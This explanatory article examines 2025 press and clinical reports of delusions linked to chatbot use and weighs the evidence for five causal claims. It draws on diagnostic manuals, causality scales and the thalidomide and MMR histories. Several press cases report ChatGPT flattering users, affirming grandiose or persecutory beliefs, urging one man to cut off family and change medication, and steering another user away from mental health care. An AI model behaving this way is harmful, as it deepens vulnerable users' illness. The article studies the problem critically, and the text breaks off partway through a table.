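# What the 2025 case reports and press accounts of chatbot-linked delusions establish

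## The reports of 2025 and the claims made from them

AI-associated delusions are delusions that appear or worsen while a person is using a chatbot. The press calls them "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. During 2025 journalists, and then psychiatrists, described people who had talked at great length with chatbots, mostly OpenAI's ChatGPT, and had come to believe that they had made a world-changing discovery, that the chatbot was conscious or divine, or that those around them were plotting against them. Some lost jobs and relationships, some went into hospital, and a few died. Few people dispute that these users became unwell, but people disagree about what the chatbots contributed.

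### Delusions, psychosis and first episodes

DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines a delusion roughly as a fixed belief that does not yield to contrary evidence. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with the one in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's manual, which adds that the belief must not be normal in the person's culture. Someone who convinces himself over a weekend that he has refuted Einstein, and drops the idea when a physicist shows him the error, is wrong but not deluded. A congregation that awaits a messiah is not deluded either, though a member who concludes that he is the messiah may well be.

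National Geographic's *What is AI-induced psychosis?* describes familiar kinds of delusion: persecutory (others are plotting against me), grandiose (I have exceptional powers or talents) and erotomanic (someone is secretly in a romance with me). Religious delusions, which often involve a divine mission, overlap with the grandiose kind.

Psychosis is the broader state of lost contact with reality. It may include delusions, hallucinations (perceptions without an outside source, such as a voice in an empty room) and disorganized thought, which shows in speech that jumps between unconnected ideas or stops making sense. Hudon and Stip (2025) write in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* that the DSM requires one or more of the core symptoms, usually with a serious decline in functioning.

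First-episode psychosis is a person's first psychotic illness, but the person may have been unwell before it. Many illnesses of the schizophrenia type begin with a prodrome, an early stage when symptoms emerge, which tends to occur in adolescence and early adulthood. According to the 2026 review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, people of that age are also the heaviest users of generative AI. Some of them will therefore have a first episode during a period of heavy chatbot use even if the chatbot has no effect on their illness.

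### How a chatbot comes to agree

A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. The model computes which words are likely to follow the conversation so far, adds a piece of text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) stress in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that a reply can therefore sound sympathetic or authoritative with no real comprehension or verified fact behind it, and that users may not realise this.

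Developers then train the model further by having people rate its replies and adjusting it to make the kinds of replies they rate highly more likely. Au Yeung and colleagues cite research in which raters preferred answers that matched their own beliefs, whether or not the answers were accurate. Rewarding enough of those preferences produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user, even if the developers don't intend it. In SycEval, a 2025 test of sycophancy built from mathematical and medical questions, models gave up a correct answer to fit a user's mistaken one 14.66% of the time.

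The user's own messages can also lead a model to agree, apart from any training on approval. The model predicts each reply from the whole conversation, half of which the user writes, so a request for prophecy in prophetic language makes a prophetic reply likely. Users can also edit their messages, ask for a fresh reply and carry on from whichever version they prefer. This user steering makes blame hard to assign, because the user shapes the replies, which in turn shape what the user believes and types next.

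### From a warning to hospital records

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor of psychiatry in Denmark, experimented with it and had a gut feeling that it could be risky for people prone to delusions. He published this concern in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. It was still speculative, and his argument differed from the one that is now usual. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, he thought that the conversations felt very real while the technology was too complex for most users to understand, which left room for paranoia. By 2025 he was emphasising flattery, and said that chatbots optimised on user feedback tend to confirm and praise people regardless of what they say.

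The press stories began in the spring of 2025. Au Yeung and colleagues cite early ones including Miles Klee's May article in *Rolling Stone*, about people losing loved ones to "spiritual fantasies", and Kashmir Hill's article in *The New York Times* on 13 June. They came soon after an April update that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, which OpenAI quickly withdrew. In *Delusions by design?* (July 2025), the London psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues examined 17 cases from the published stories and found three recurring themes. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* lists these as a revelation about the nature of reality, a belief that the AI is sentient or divine, and a romantic or other attachment to it.

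That summer psychiatrists began speaking publicly about what they were seeing. On 11 August Keith Sakata, of the University of California, San Francisco, posted that he had seen 12 people go into hospital that year after "losing touch with reality because of AI"; Dazed reproduced the post. AHCJ's *Health Journalism Glossary*, a reference for health reporters, cites his caveat that AI may not cause psychosis but can "supercharge vulnerabilities". On 21 August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association, who said that the field had many anecdotes but lacked the empirical evidence to understand them.

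Some now saw Østergaard's warning as a successful prediction. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, called it "uncomfortably prescient". Since 2023 Østergaard had received many messages from chatbot users and, especially, their relatives, which he took as support. That support calls for some caution, because a psychiatrist who publishes a warning will hear mostly from people whose experience fits it. To his credit, he did not rely on the messages alone. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*, an editorial that the journal accepted on 26 July, Østergaard (2025) wrote of a move "from guesswork to emerging cases" and called for clinical case reports, interviews with patients and experiments on volunteers. He told his university that he was personally "quite certain" that chatbots play a causal role, but he thought his opinion "quite uninteresting" until somebody tested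 it.

Clinical case reports started to appear at the end of 2025, including one by Joseph Pierre and colleagues on a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis. Before that, academic articles relied heavily on news reports. Morrin's 17 cases came from the media. *KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025), an October article for German-speaking psychiatrists, took its main example from *The Wall Street Journal*, and in December Hudon and Stip took theirs from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation. So the number of papers grew much faster during the year than the number of patients whom a clinician had examined and written up. Companies and officials were also responding. In October, OpenAI published its own estimate of how many users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and in December the US National Association of Attorneys General wrote to the leading AI companies about "sycophantic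 and delusional" products.

The larger studies were published in 2026. Østergaard's group searched the health records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients and found cases of apparent harm, mostly worsened delusions, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. In March, *JAMA Psychiatry* published a test by Elaine Shen and colleagues of how chatbots answer psychotic prompts, which Psychiatric News covered. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, an American study of patient records, classed 28 of 215,712 patients as cases of AI psychosis. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, had a different experience from Sakata's. He told the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that he had read the news and expected a wave of such patients in his clinic, but that the wave never came.

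### The dispute over the name

James MacCabe of King's College London told *WIRED* in September 2025 that "psychosis is a misnomer", and he preferred "AI delusional disorder". O'Toole (2025), in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, recorded the remark for a mailing list of language scholars, along with the article's headline, which said that AI psychosis is "rarely psychosis at all". The headline goes too far, because under the DSM delusions alone can be enough for psychosis, and delusional disorder is itself a psychotic illness. But MacCabe had a point about what the word suggests. Most readers will take "psychosis" to mean something like schizophrenia, with voices and incoherent speech, which the reported cases mostly do not resemble.

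Morrin told Scientific American that the 17 press cases showed clear signs of delusion but none of the hallucinations or disordered thought he would expect in a more chronic illness such as schizophrenia. Au Yeung and colleagues, including Morrin, later compared the reported cases with each group of psychotic symptoms in the diagnostic manuals and found other mismatches. People with schizophrenia often withdraw from others and show less emotion. The chatbot users also withdrew from other people, but they formed intense relationships with the chatbot. Some patients with psychosis feel that an outside force is controlling their thoughts, whereas some of these users willingly let the chatbot make their decisions.

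This picture comes largely from journalism, and reporters do not conduct psychiatric examinations, so hallucinations could have gone unmentioned. Au Yeung and colleagues describe their comparison as an unvalidated narrative synthesis, and they acknowledge that a few accounts do mention hallucinations, in people who were using chatbots more and more and sleeping little. AHCJ, citing reporting by Mashable, says that the altered state often includes both delusions and hallucinations. By contrast, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a clinical case report of 2026, describes a patient with delusions and disrupted sleep but no hallucinations. "Mainly delusions" is a fair description of the published cases, but whether it holds for the unpublished ones is unknown.

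Researchers also object that the term "AI psychosis" implies that the AI caused the illness, which is still in question. They object too that people now apply it to mania without psychotic symptoms, emotional dependence on a chatbot, and even ordinary software errors. Torous complains that any case involving AI now gets the label, and that this draws attention away from people who may really have an AI-induced psychosis.

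Some defend the label. Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist at Stanford, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the term is not in any diagnostic manual but describes a real and worrying pattern of chatbots reinforcing delusions. Au Yeung and colleagues think the widely known name is useful because it may prompt doctors to ask about chatbots when a patient has new symptoms, though they call the clinical phenomenon "AI-associated psychosis." Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues chose the narrower term in *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*. It names the symptom the cases show and implies only that the symptom and chatbot use occurred together.

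### Five claims

Torous and two co-authors have tried to sort the cases by the chatbot's role. As he described it to the Harvard Gazette, the chatbot is a catalyst if it brings on psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them, an amplifier if it worsens an existing illness, and an object if the delusion is about the chatbot. It is a co-author if it helps to develop a story that pushes the user towards risky acts. If someone who is already developing schizophrenia decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers, the chatbot is the object of the delusion, and taking it away would probably not stop the illness. If a patient manages a known illness well until he loses sleep and friends over an all-night romance with a chatbot, the chatbot is an amplifier. A newspaper story about either case could read much like one about a case in which the chatbot was a catalyst.

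People who discuss the 2025 reports often slide between claims that need quite different evidence. There are five.

1. **Chatbots have affirmed delusions.** A complete chat log in which a user states a delusional belief and the model's reply endorses it would be evidence for this.
2. **This worsened particular people's illness.** Evidence would be a patient whose recorded symptoms deepened during heavy chatbot use, eased when the use stopped and deepened again when it resumed.
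3. **Chatbot use has started psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.** Evidence would be a study that followed thousands of healthy people, similar in family history, sleep and drug use, and found that the heavy chatbot users fell ill more often.
4. **Chatbot use has raised the number of people who fall ill.** Evidence would be a rise in first-episode psychosis across a whole population that followed the spread of chatbots and that no other change could explain.
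5. **Training models to please does the harm, rather than users steering the model and keeping the replies they like.** Evidence would be an experiment that assigned people at random to two models, alike except for the approval training, and found that false beliefs hardened mainly in those who used the approval-trained one, though both groups steered equally.

Someone can accept one of these claims and consistently reject the next. A chat log may show a chatbot endorsing a delusion that was already as firm as it would ever get, in which case the endorsement did not make the illness worse. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it plausible that early, unrecognised symptoms lead people to use chatbots heavily, and that the use then makes the symptoms worse. That would support the claim about worsening but would be no evidence for or against the claim about healthy people.

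The claim about the number of psychosis cases is hard to interpret. Chatbots could make a few healthy people psychotic without visibly changing the national figures, and the total could also stay the same if they helped as many people as they harmed. They could also bring on psychosis earlier in people who would have developed it anyway, which would raise one year's count without harming anyone who would otherwise have stayed well.

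If approval training causes most of the harm, developers can reduce that harm by changing how they train their models. If steering by users matters more, a blunter model will help less, because a determined user can keep regenerating replies until one agrees.

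## What a single case can and cannot prove

Most of the evidence from 2025 consists of accounts of individual people, written by journalists or psychiatrists. Doctors have long argued over how far to trust such accounts, mostly when a patient falls ill after taking a new drug. A case report, a clinician's published account of one patient, has no comparison group, and advocates of evidence-based medicine rank it far below a randomised trial.

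The Leiden epidemiologist Vandenbroucke (2001), in *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series*, replied that this ranking serves only the final evaluation of a treatment or test. Somebody must first notice that there is something to test, and case reports are good for that. He described them as highly sensitive to novelty but less specific, meaning that they catch much of what is new, along with a good deal that turns out to be false. He credited them with prompting most, if not all, of a then-recent series of drug withdrawals.

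Vandenbroucke also cited an earlier review that had followed up 47 anecdotal reports of side effects and rated 35 of them, about three-quarters, "clearly correct". He thought this amazingly good, though he could find no repetition of the study. The figure doesn't apply to chatbots, because the reports concerned drugs, which everyone already knew to act on the body, whereas whether a chatbot can make someone psychotic is still in dispute.

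Vandenbroucke described when anecdotes are likely to be right. His "rule of four", drawn from research on poisoning at work, requires at least four cases, a risk at least four times the normal one, and a single doctor or agency who sees the cases within a fairly short time. Keith Sakata's 12 hospital patients meet the first condition, but nobody knows how many heavy chatbot users his hospital would have admitted with psychosis anyway. The rule also implies that doctors will miss smaller effects on more common illnesses. If chatbots raised the risk of psychosis by a fifth, a clinic that usually sees fifty new patients a year would see sixty, but clinics sometimes see that many by chance.

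Drug regulators use the term "safety signal" for a pattern in reports that justifies investigating a possible harm but does not establish it. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden assesses suspected side effects for the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring programme. According to UMC's *Clinical assessment*, a signal typically needs more than one case report. The chatbot stories of 2025 came from many places and resembled one another, so they easily justified an investigation. Such investigations have confirmed some suspected harms and refuted others.

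### Thalidomide and the MMR vaccine

Thalidomide was a sedative that a German company released in the late 1950s, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It sold in 46 countries, and *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports that it was heavily advertised as completely safe until its ban in November 1961. By then doctors were seeing babies with phocomelia, a malformation in which the hands or feet grow almost directly from the trunk. Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, found that 41 of 46 mothers of such babies had taken the drug early in pregnancy. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, independently reported the same suspected link in a letter to *The Lancet*.

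Establishing who had taken the drug was harder than it sounds. Time's *Medicine* tells how a Scottish doctor, A. L. Speirs, questioned ten mothers of malformed babies and got vague or negative answers, then got the same from their doctors. He had the prescription records searched, and they implicated the drug in eight of the ten cases. (A chat log has the same advantage over a relative's memory of what a chatbot said.)

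Comparisons then confirmed the suspicion. In one German study, 34 of 50 mothers of malformed babies had taken thalidomide, against 2 of 90 in the comparison group. Phocomelia had been among the rarest birth defects until 1960, according to Time's *Drugs*. Lenz later showed a court that its frequency had followed thalidomide sales with a lag of eight months, the delay one would expect from a drug that does its damage early in pregnancy. The epidemic ended about eight months after the drug left the market. Researchers first demonstrated the effect in rats and rabbits five months after the withdrawal, according to *The History of Thalidomide*.

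Case reports misled people about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. In February 1998, Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* describing 12 children who had bowel problems and had lost skills such as speech. In eight cases, the parents or a doctor linked the first behavioural symptoms to the vaccine. The researchers acknowledged that they had not proved an association, but Wakefield publicly questioned the combined vaccine, and many British parents refused it.

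The short gap between MMR vaccination and the first signs of autism was weak evidence that the vaccine was to blame, though it impressed people. Children usually get their first MMR dose soon after their first birthday, and parents often first notice autism during the second year of life. If a country vaccinates hundreds of thousands of toddlers a year, some will show their first signs of autism within days of the injection even if the vaccine is harmless.

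The deciding evidence came from comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated children. Kreesten Madsen and colleagues (2002), in *A Population-Based Study of Measles, Mumps, and Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, followed 537,303 Danish children through national registers. The vaccinated children had 0.92 times the unvaccinated children's risk of autistic disorder, with a confidence interval of 0.68 to 1.24, and diagnoses did not cluster at any particular interval after the injection. *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's article in 2010, after a British disciplinary panel found serious misconduct. The article had falsely presented the children as consecutive referrals to a clinic, but twelve honest case reports could have misled readers in the same way.

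### How far evidence should move an opinion

A likelihood ratio helps to explain why the thalidomide cases deserved so much more weight. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

The odds someone should give the claim after seeing the evidence are the odds they gave it before, multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however vivid or distressing the evidence is.

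Claim 4 is that chatbots have raised the number of people who fall ill. Suppose that in one country 5,000 heavy chatbot users a year would become psychotic by coincidence, and that each case has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching a reporter. If chatbots cause no psychosis, reporters should hear of about 50 cases a year. If chatbots cause another 5,000 cases, reporters should hear of about 100. The probability of finding at least twenty cases is over 99.9% in either situation, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, and learning that newspapers have found at least twenty is no reason to believe claim 4 or to reject it.

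The conclusion depends on how many cases arise by coincidence. If there were only 100 a year, reporters would expect to hear of one, and hearing of twenty would be practically impossible unless something was producing more. Hardly any babies had phocomelia without thalidomide, so a few dozen cases in one region needed an explanation. Psychosis is much more common, and hundreds of millions of people used chatbots in 2025. The number of coincidental cases still has to be estimated, but it need not be large to account for twenty newspaper stories.

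Vandenbroucke gives an older example in which the exposure, pregnancy, is very common. In 1888 Paul Ehrlich published the first case of aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow fails to make blood cells. The patient happened to be a pregnant young woman. Pregnancy stayed on the list of possible causes, and further cases in pregnant women were published. Vandenbroucke and colleagues eventually pointed out that there were fewer of these cases than one would expect, given the enormous number of pregnancies since 1888. Several patients also did not improve when the pregnancy ended, or did not relapse in the next one.

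The number of stories would be evidence that chatbots do harm if anyone knew what fraction of cases reporters hear about, but nobody does. In the invented country, a hundred stories could mean 10,000 cases of which 1% reached a reporter, or 5,000 of which 2% did. Publicity raises that fraction, because families who read the first article realise that they have a story too. The count can therefore climb steeply while the number of ill people stays the same. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely than others to be noticed, reported or published.

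Claim 1 is far easier to support. It is only that chatbots have affirmed delusions, so a single instance is enough. If no chatbot had ever done this, a log that appears to show it would have to be forged, misread, or produced by a hidden instruction to play along. Suppose a careful check leaves a 1 in 100 chance that one of these would produce such a convincing log. If chatbots do affirm delusions, such a log is almost certain to turn up somewhere, so the likelihood ratio is close to 100. A sceptic who had put the odds at 10 to 1 against the claim should now put them at 10 to 1 in favour, and a second, independent log of the same quality would make them 1,000 to 1. A single log that the company's own records authenticate would nearly settle the question.

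It settles none of the other four claims, and it gives no idea how often chatbots affirm delusions.

### Judging whether the exposure caused the illness

Doctors have checklists for judging how much to believe a report about a particular patient. In *Methodological quality and synthesis of case series and case reports* (2018), Murad and colleagues proposed eight questions under the headings of selection, ascertainment, causality and reporting. *Hemolysis during open heart surgery in patients with hereditary spherocytosis*, which used the questions to grade the cases it reviewed, reprints the full list. The selection question is whether the patients represent everyone the investigator saw or whether similar patients may have gone unreported. The ascertainment questions are whether the author adequately established the exposure and the outcome. For a chatbot case, that means dated chat logs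 and a psychiatric examination rather than a relative's impression.

The causality questions cover other explanations, withdrawal and re-exposure, dose, and whether follow-up was long enough. Drug-safety specialists had already turned similar questions into a score. The best-known version comes from *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981). The table shows the points as given in LiverTox, a US government reference on liver damage from drugs, beside the nearest equivalent for a chatbot. "Do not know" always scores 0.

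| Question | Yes | No | Nearest equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports? | +1 | 0 | Detailed published cases, if the rater finds them convincing |
| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | Symptoms began after the chatbot use |
| Did it improve when the drug stopped? | +1 | 0 | Symptoms eased once the chats stopped |
| Did it return when the drug resumed? | +2 | −1 | Symptoms returned once the chats resumed |
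| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | Sleep loss, drugs, an illness already under way |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | None |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | None |
| Did severity follow the dose? | +1 | 0 | Symptoms rose and fell with hours of use |
| Was there a similar reaction before? | +1 | 0 | An earlier episode with a chatbot |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | A clinician observed the delusions |

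A total of 9 or more makes the reaction "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

An invented patient, a man of thirty, starts talking to a chatbot for ten hours a day and within three weeks believes he has found a new law of physics. He is also smoking cannabis and sleeping three hours a night. A hospital takes away his phone and gives him an antipsychotic, and he recovers. He scores +2 for timing, +1 because a psychiatrist observed the delusion, and −1 for the cannabis and lost sleep. He gets no point for recovering because, under LiverTox's instructions, improvement doesn't count when it follows treatment of an underlying illness. His total is 2, so the chatbot is a "possible" cause.

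Now suppose the chats were the same, but he had slept normally and taken no drugs, a thorough examination had found no other cause, he had recovered at home just by stopping the chats, and he had relapsed when he resumed them. He would score 8, at the top of "probable". A rater who regarded the earlier published cases as conclusive would add a point and raise the rating to "definite".

Naranjo and colleagues developed the scale because experts often disagreed. When six doctors and pharmacists judged 63 published drug reactions by the usual definitions, pairs of them chose the same category in only 41% to 57% of cases. With the scale, agreement rose to between 83% and 92%. Most of the remaining disagreement came from the question about other causes, which is also the hardest one to answer in the chatbot cases. Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged that their raters could agree and all be wrong,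 since no independent standard existed to show which reactions the drugs had caused. Later users have sometimes agreed less. LiverTox cites a Spanish study of 225 suspected liver injuries in which two reviewers using the scale agreed only 45% of the time.

Missing information is a problem even in hospitals. In *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021) examined 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that four of the scale's ten questions were answered "unknown" more than 85% of the time. A newspaper profile of a chatbot user will usually have more gaps.

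The WHO-UMC system uses categories instead of points, and its highest category has stricter requirements. A "certain" case must involve an objective and specific medical disorder, or an effect that pharmacologists already recognise, such as a severe allergic reaction immediately after a drug the patient has had before. No other event qualifies, even if it returns on re-exposure. Psychosis has many causes and looks much the same whatever the cause, so on a strict reading no chatbot case could be rated above "probable". A case is rated no higher than "possible" if another explanation is equally likely, or if nobody knows what happened after the exposure stopped. According to WHO-UMC's guidance, such assessments reduce disagreement but cannot prove a connection or measure how much a drug contributed.

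Some single cases prove a cause. Smith (2008), in *Why do we need Cases Journal?*, notes that Jeff Aronson and others have described circumstances in which a case report gives definitive evidence. An example would be a kidney stone made of a drug the patient had taken, since nothing else could have put it there. The closest thing in a chatbot case is a delusion built from names and phrases that first appear in the chatbot's replies. That would be good evidence of where the delusion's content came from, but the patient might still have become deluded about something else without the chatbot.

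### How the person would have fared without the chatbot

Claims 2 and 3 both depend on a counterfactual, or what would have happened if one thing had been different. The claim that a chatbot worsened a man's illness, for example, means that he would have been less ill without it. Nobody can observe that, because he cannot both use the chatbot and not use it in the same month. Investigators have to estimate it from how he fares at other times or how similar people fare without chatbots.

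Improvement after a patient loses access to a chatbot is, by itself, weak evidence for claim 2. Suppose that 80% of patients whom a chatbot had made worse would improve within two weeks of entering hospital without their phones. Patients whom the chatbot had not affected would get the same medication and sleep, so perhaps 70% of them would improve too. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 70, or about 1.14, which would raise the probability of the claim from 50% to 53%.

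Re-exposure can provide stronger evidence. WHO-UMC observes that doctors can rarely justify giving a suspect drug again, but chatbot users often go back of their own accord. If 60% of those whom the chatbot harms relapse within a month of resuming, against 20% of the others, one relapse gives a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of harm from the chatbot, and two independent relapses give a ratio of 9. But an early relapse can also lead someone back to the chatbot. A man who is starting to relapse for some other reason may lie awake at night and open the chatbot again, and his family will remember that the chats resumed just before the delusions did. Comparing dated logs with notes on his sleep and mood can help show whether his chatbot use or his condition changed first.

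Even a planned re-exposure can be ambiguous. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a 2026 case report, gives a Naranjo score of 7 but qualifies it. The patient's depression returned on re-exposure, but the drug leaves the body slowly, and about a quarter of it would have remained after the two-week break. Chatbots can present a similar problem, because a conviction can persist after a patient stops using one, and some chatbots keep notes from earlier conversations. If the patient resumes after two weeks, a delusion that appears then may be a continuation of the old one.

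Claim 3 needs a longer counterfactual, because it is true only if the person would have stayed well without the chatbot. Take the hypothetical case of a 22-year-old student who has never been psychotic, whose brother has schizophrenia, and who falls ill after a month of constant chatbot use. His family history does not rule out the chatbot as a cause. LiverTox's instructions distinguish a susceptibility from an alternative cause, and a vulnerable person may never fall ill unless something triggers the illness. But the student might also have fallen ill at 23 without using a chatbot. If he recovered, stopped using chatbots and stayed well for ten years without medication, claim 3 would be more plausible in his case, though some people only ever have one psychotic episode.

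A comparison group could show how often chatbots cause psychosis among similar students, but not whether they caused it in a particular student. Suppose that 10 in every 100 such students become psychotic by the age of thirty without chatbots, and 12 in every 100 with them, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. If chatbots protected nobody, two of the twelve would have stayed well without them, but their case reports might read exactly like those of the other ten.

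## Press stories and court filings

Press stories about chatbot users in 2025 drew on very different evidence. Some journalists had read long chat logs and spoken to the user, while others had only a wife's or sister's account.

### What the reporters had seen

Miles Klee's May article in *Rolling Stone* drew on Reddit posts in which, according to Tangermann's *AI-Induced Psychosis*, users described the delusions of people close to them. Klee discussed one of his main cases on the KQED podcast episode *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*. A woman he calls Kat told him that her husband had begun by using a chatbot to compose messages, moved on to philosophical questions, and within weeks become someone she hardly recognised. By their last meeting he feared spies, made her switch off her phone and claimed to know secrets she wouldn't believe. Another wife shared a photograph of one exchange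 with the magazine, but the article depended mainly on what partners and relatives remembered. Kat was well placed to describe her husband's behaviour, but not to know what the chatbot had written to him or whether he would have become paranoid that year anyway.

In June, Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025) collected a larger set of such accounts. One man called ChatGPT "Mama", dressed in robes and posted about being the messiah of a new AI religion. Another cut off everyone who tried to help him and became homeless. The informants were mostly former spouses, siblings and friends, and some provided screenshots. In one exchange, ChatGPT wrote that it had detected evidence that the FBI was targeting the user, compared him to Jesus and Adam, and steered him away from mental health care. The article mentions no medical records.

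Two psychiatrists read exchanges for Futurism. Ragy Girgis of Columbia University said that nobody should feed a psychotic person's ideas in this way, and he could judge that from a screenshot. Nina Vasan of Stanford said that the chatbots were worsening delusions. She may well be right, but screenshots can't establish this because they don't show how ill the users would have been without the replies. People close to the users disagreed about how much ChatGPT contributed. One woman thought it had accelerated her former partner's breakdown but was not the only factor. Another informant was certain that a loved one would never have broken down without it, but probably had no better evidence than the woman did.

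Later that month Futurism published a follow-up about people whose families or doctors had committed them to psychiatric hospitals. Slashdot's *People Are Being Committed After Spiraling Into 'ChatGPT Psychosis'* summarises it. The sources were again spouses, friends, children and parents, along with a San Francisco psychiatrist who had seen similar cases in his practice. An involuntary admission is harder to misremember than a strange remark and is good evidence that somebody was seriously ill, but it is no better than the remark as evidence of the cause.

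Kashmir Hill's June article in *The New York Times* had much stronger documents for its main case. Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that reality is an illusion run by some outside intelligence. According to eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*, ChatGPT then called him one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within, and suggested that he drop his friends and family and change his medication. Torres gave Hill the transcript of a single week of his conversations, which ran to more than 2,000 pages. Hill relied on Torres and his mother for the statement that he had no history of an illness that could cause a break with reality.

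The psychologist Gary Marcus told the paper that people who write strange things to chatbots may get strange and unsafe replies, according to Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'*. News stories mostly quote the chatbot's most alarming lines, which show that it affirmed something bizarre. Readers need the transcript to tell who introduced the idea.

When Torres eventually accused ChatGPT of lying to him, it replied that it had manipulated him and twelve other people, and encouraged him to alert the press. Its claim about the twelve others is worthless as evidence, because the model had no access to their conversations and was producing a plausible answer to an accusation. Hill reported that technology journalists at the paper had also received quite a few messages from other people whom ChatGPT had told to blow the whistle. Users whose delusions involve exposing a secret are therefore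 more likely to reach a reporter than users who believe they must hide.

Hill's second case was "Allyson", a 29-year-old mother of two who felt unseen in her marriage. She asked ChatGPT to put her in touch with a higher plane, the way one might use a Ouija board, and came to believe she was talking to non-physical beings, one of whom was her true partner. Her husband, Andrew, said she attacked him during an argument about it, and the police charged her with domestic assault. Hill spoke to both of them, which is unusual in this literature. Allyson insisted she was not crazy, but Andrew thought she had become a different person in three months.

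In the same article, Kent Taylor described how his 35-year-old son, who had a long psychiatric history, became infatuated with an AI character and charged at police officers with a knife. They shot him dead. Tangermann's *Death Spiral* reports that the son had already been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. If the chatbot made him worse, his case supports claim 2, but it can't support claim 3, which concerns people who would otherwise have stayed well.

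In July *The Wall Street Journal* profiled Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old man with autism. According to Futurism, he had used ChatGPT for computer problems until March, when he asked for feedback on his theory of faster-than-light travel. The replies were flattering, and included claims that he could bend time and assurances that he was mentally sound, even when he suspected otherwise. Within months he had been hospitalized three times, lost his job and been diagnosed with a severe manic episode. His mother found the chat logs and the paper quoted from them, so his is one of the few press cases with both a record of the replies and a clinical diagnosis.

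Irwin's mother also asked ChatGPT to report what had gone wrong, and it replied that it had failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic episode. The headline presented this as an admission, but it has the same defect as ChatGPT's confession to Torres, because Irwin's mother had asked for an account of a failure and the model produced one. The earlier replies, written while Irwin was becoming ill, are far better evidence.

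On 23 November *The New York Times* reported that it had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. This was the largest press count of the year. "Mental health crises" is a broader category than delusions, and the newspaper did not publish a list that would let outsiders check the histories or see how many people had already appeared in other stories.

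### Reviews of the press stories

Morrin and colleagues' review of press cases, published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in March 2026, drew on 20 media reports, up from the 17 cases in the preprint. According to Israel National News, Morrin concluded that chatbots may sometimes validate or reinforce grandiose and other delusional ideas, especially in people already susceptible to psychosis. He considered it unclear whether a chatbot alone can trigger psychosis in someone without that vulnerability. He and his colleagues recommended clinical trials that monitor chatbot use and involve mental health professionals.

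Comparing the twenty articles reveals common themes, such as chatbots using mystical language or hinting that a cosmic being is speaking through them, but it doesn't supply the medical records they lack. Clinical details also become less precise as they pass from one writer to the next. Israel National News says that the chatbots appeared to intensify "hallucinations or delusional beliefs", but Morrin told Scientific American that the preprint's cases showed no hallucinations. The added cases may have differed, or a journalist may have used "hallucinations" loosely.

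The American research organisation RAND also compiled cases. Its *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) mentions an analysis of 43 cases, which identified ways the conversations reinforced beliefs such as being in touch with the universe or a higher power. Adding these 43 to Morrin's 20 and the newspaper's nearly 50 would count some people more than once.

The most systematic study of the coverage is *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, by Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) in Montreal. They searched Google News for English and French articles about specific people whose mental health had deteriorated around the time they used a chatbot, and screened the first 100 results for each query. They kept 71 of 214 articles, covering 36 separate cases, and two coders recorded what each article said. They studied the reporting and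 state that they did not try to verify the events.

Many articles lacked some details, so most figures below cover only the 61 articles for which the relevant item was coded.

| What the articles reported | Number of articles |
|---|---|
| *Main evidence* | |
| Chat logs or screenshots | 34 of 61 |
| Family testimony | 8 of 61 |
| Lawsuit or complaint | 7 of 61 |
| Several kinds of source | 4 of 61 |
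| Police or medical documents | 1 of 61 |
| *Wording about cause* | |
| "Alleged" | 33 of 61 |
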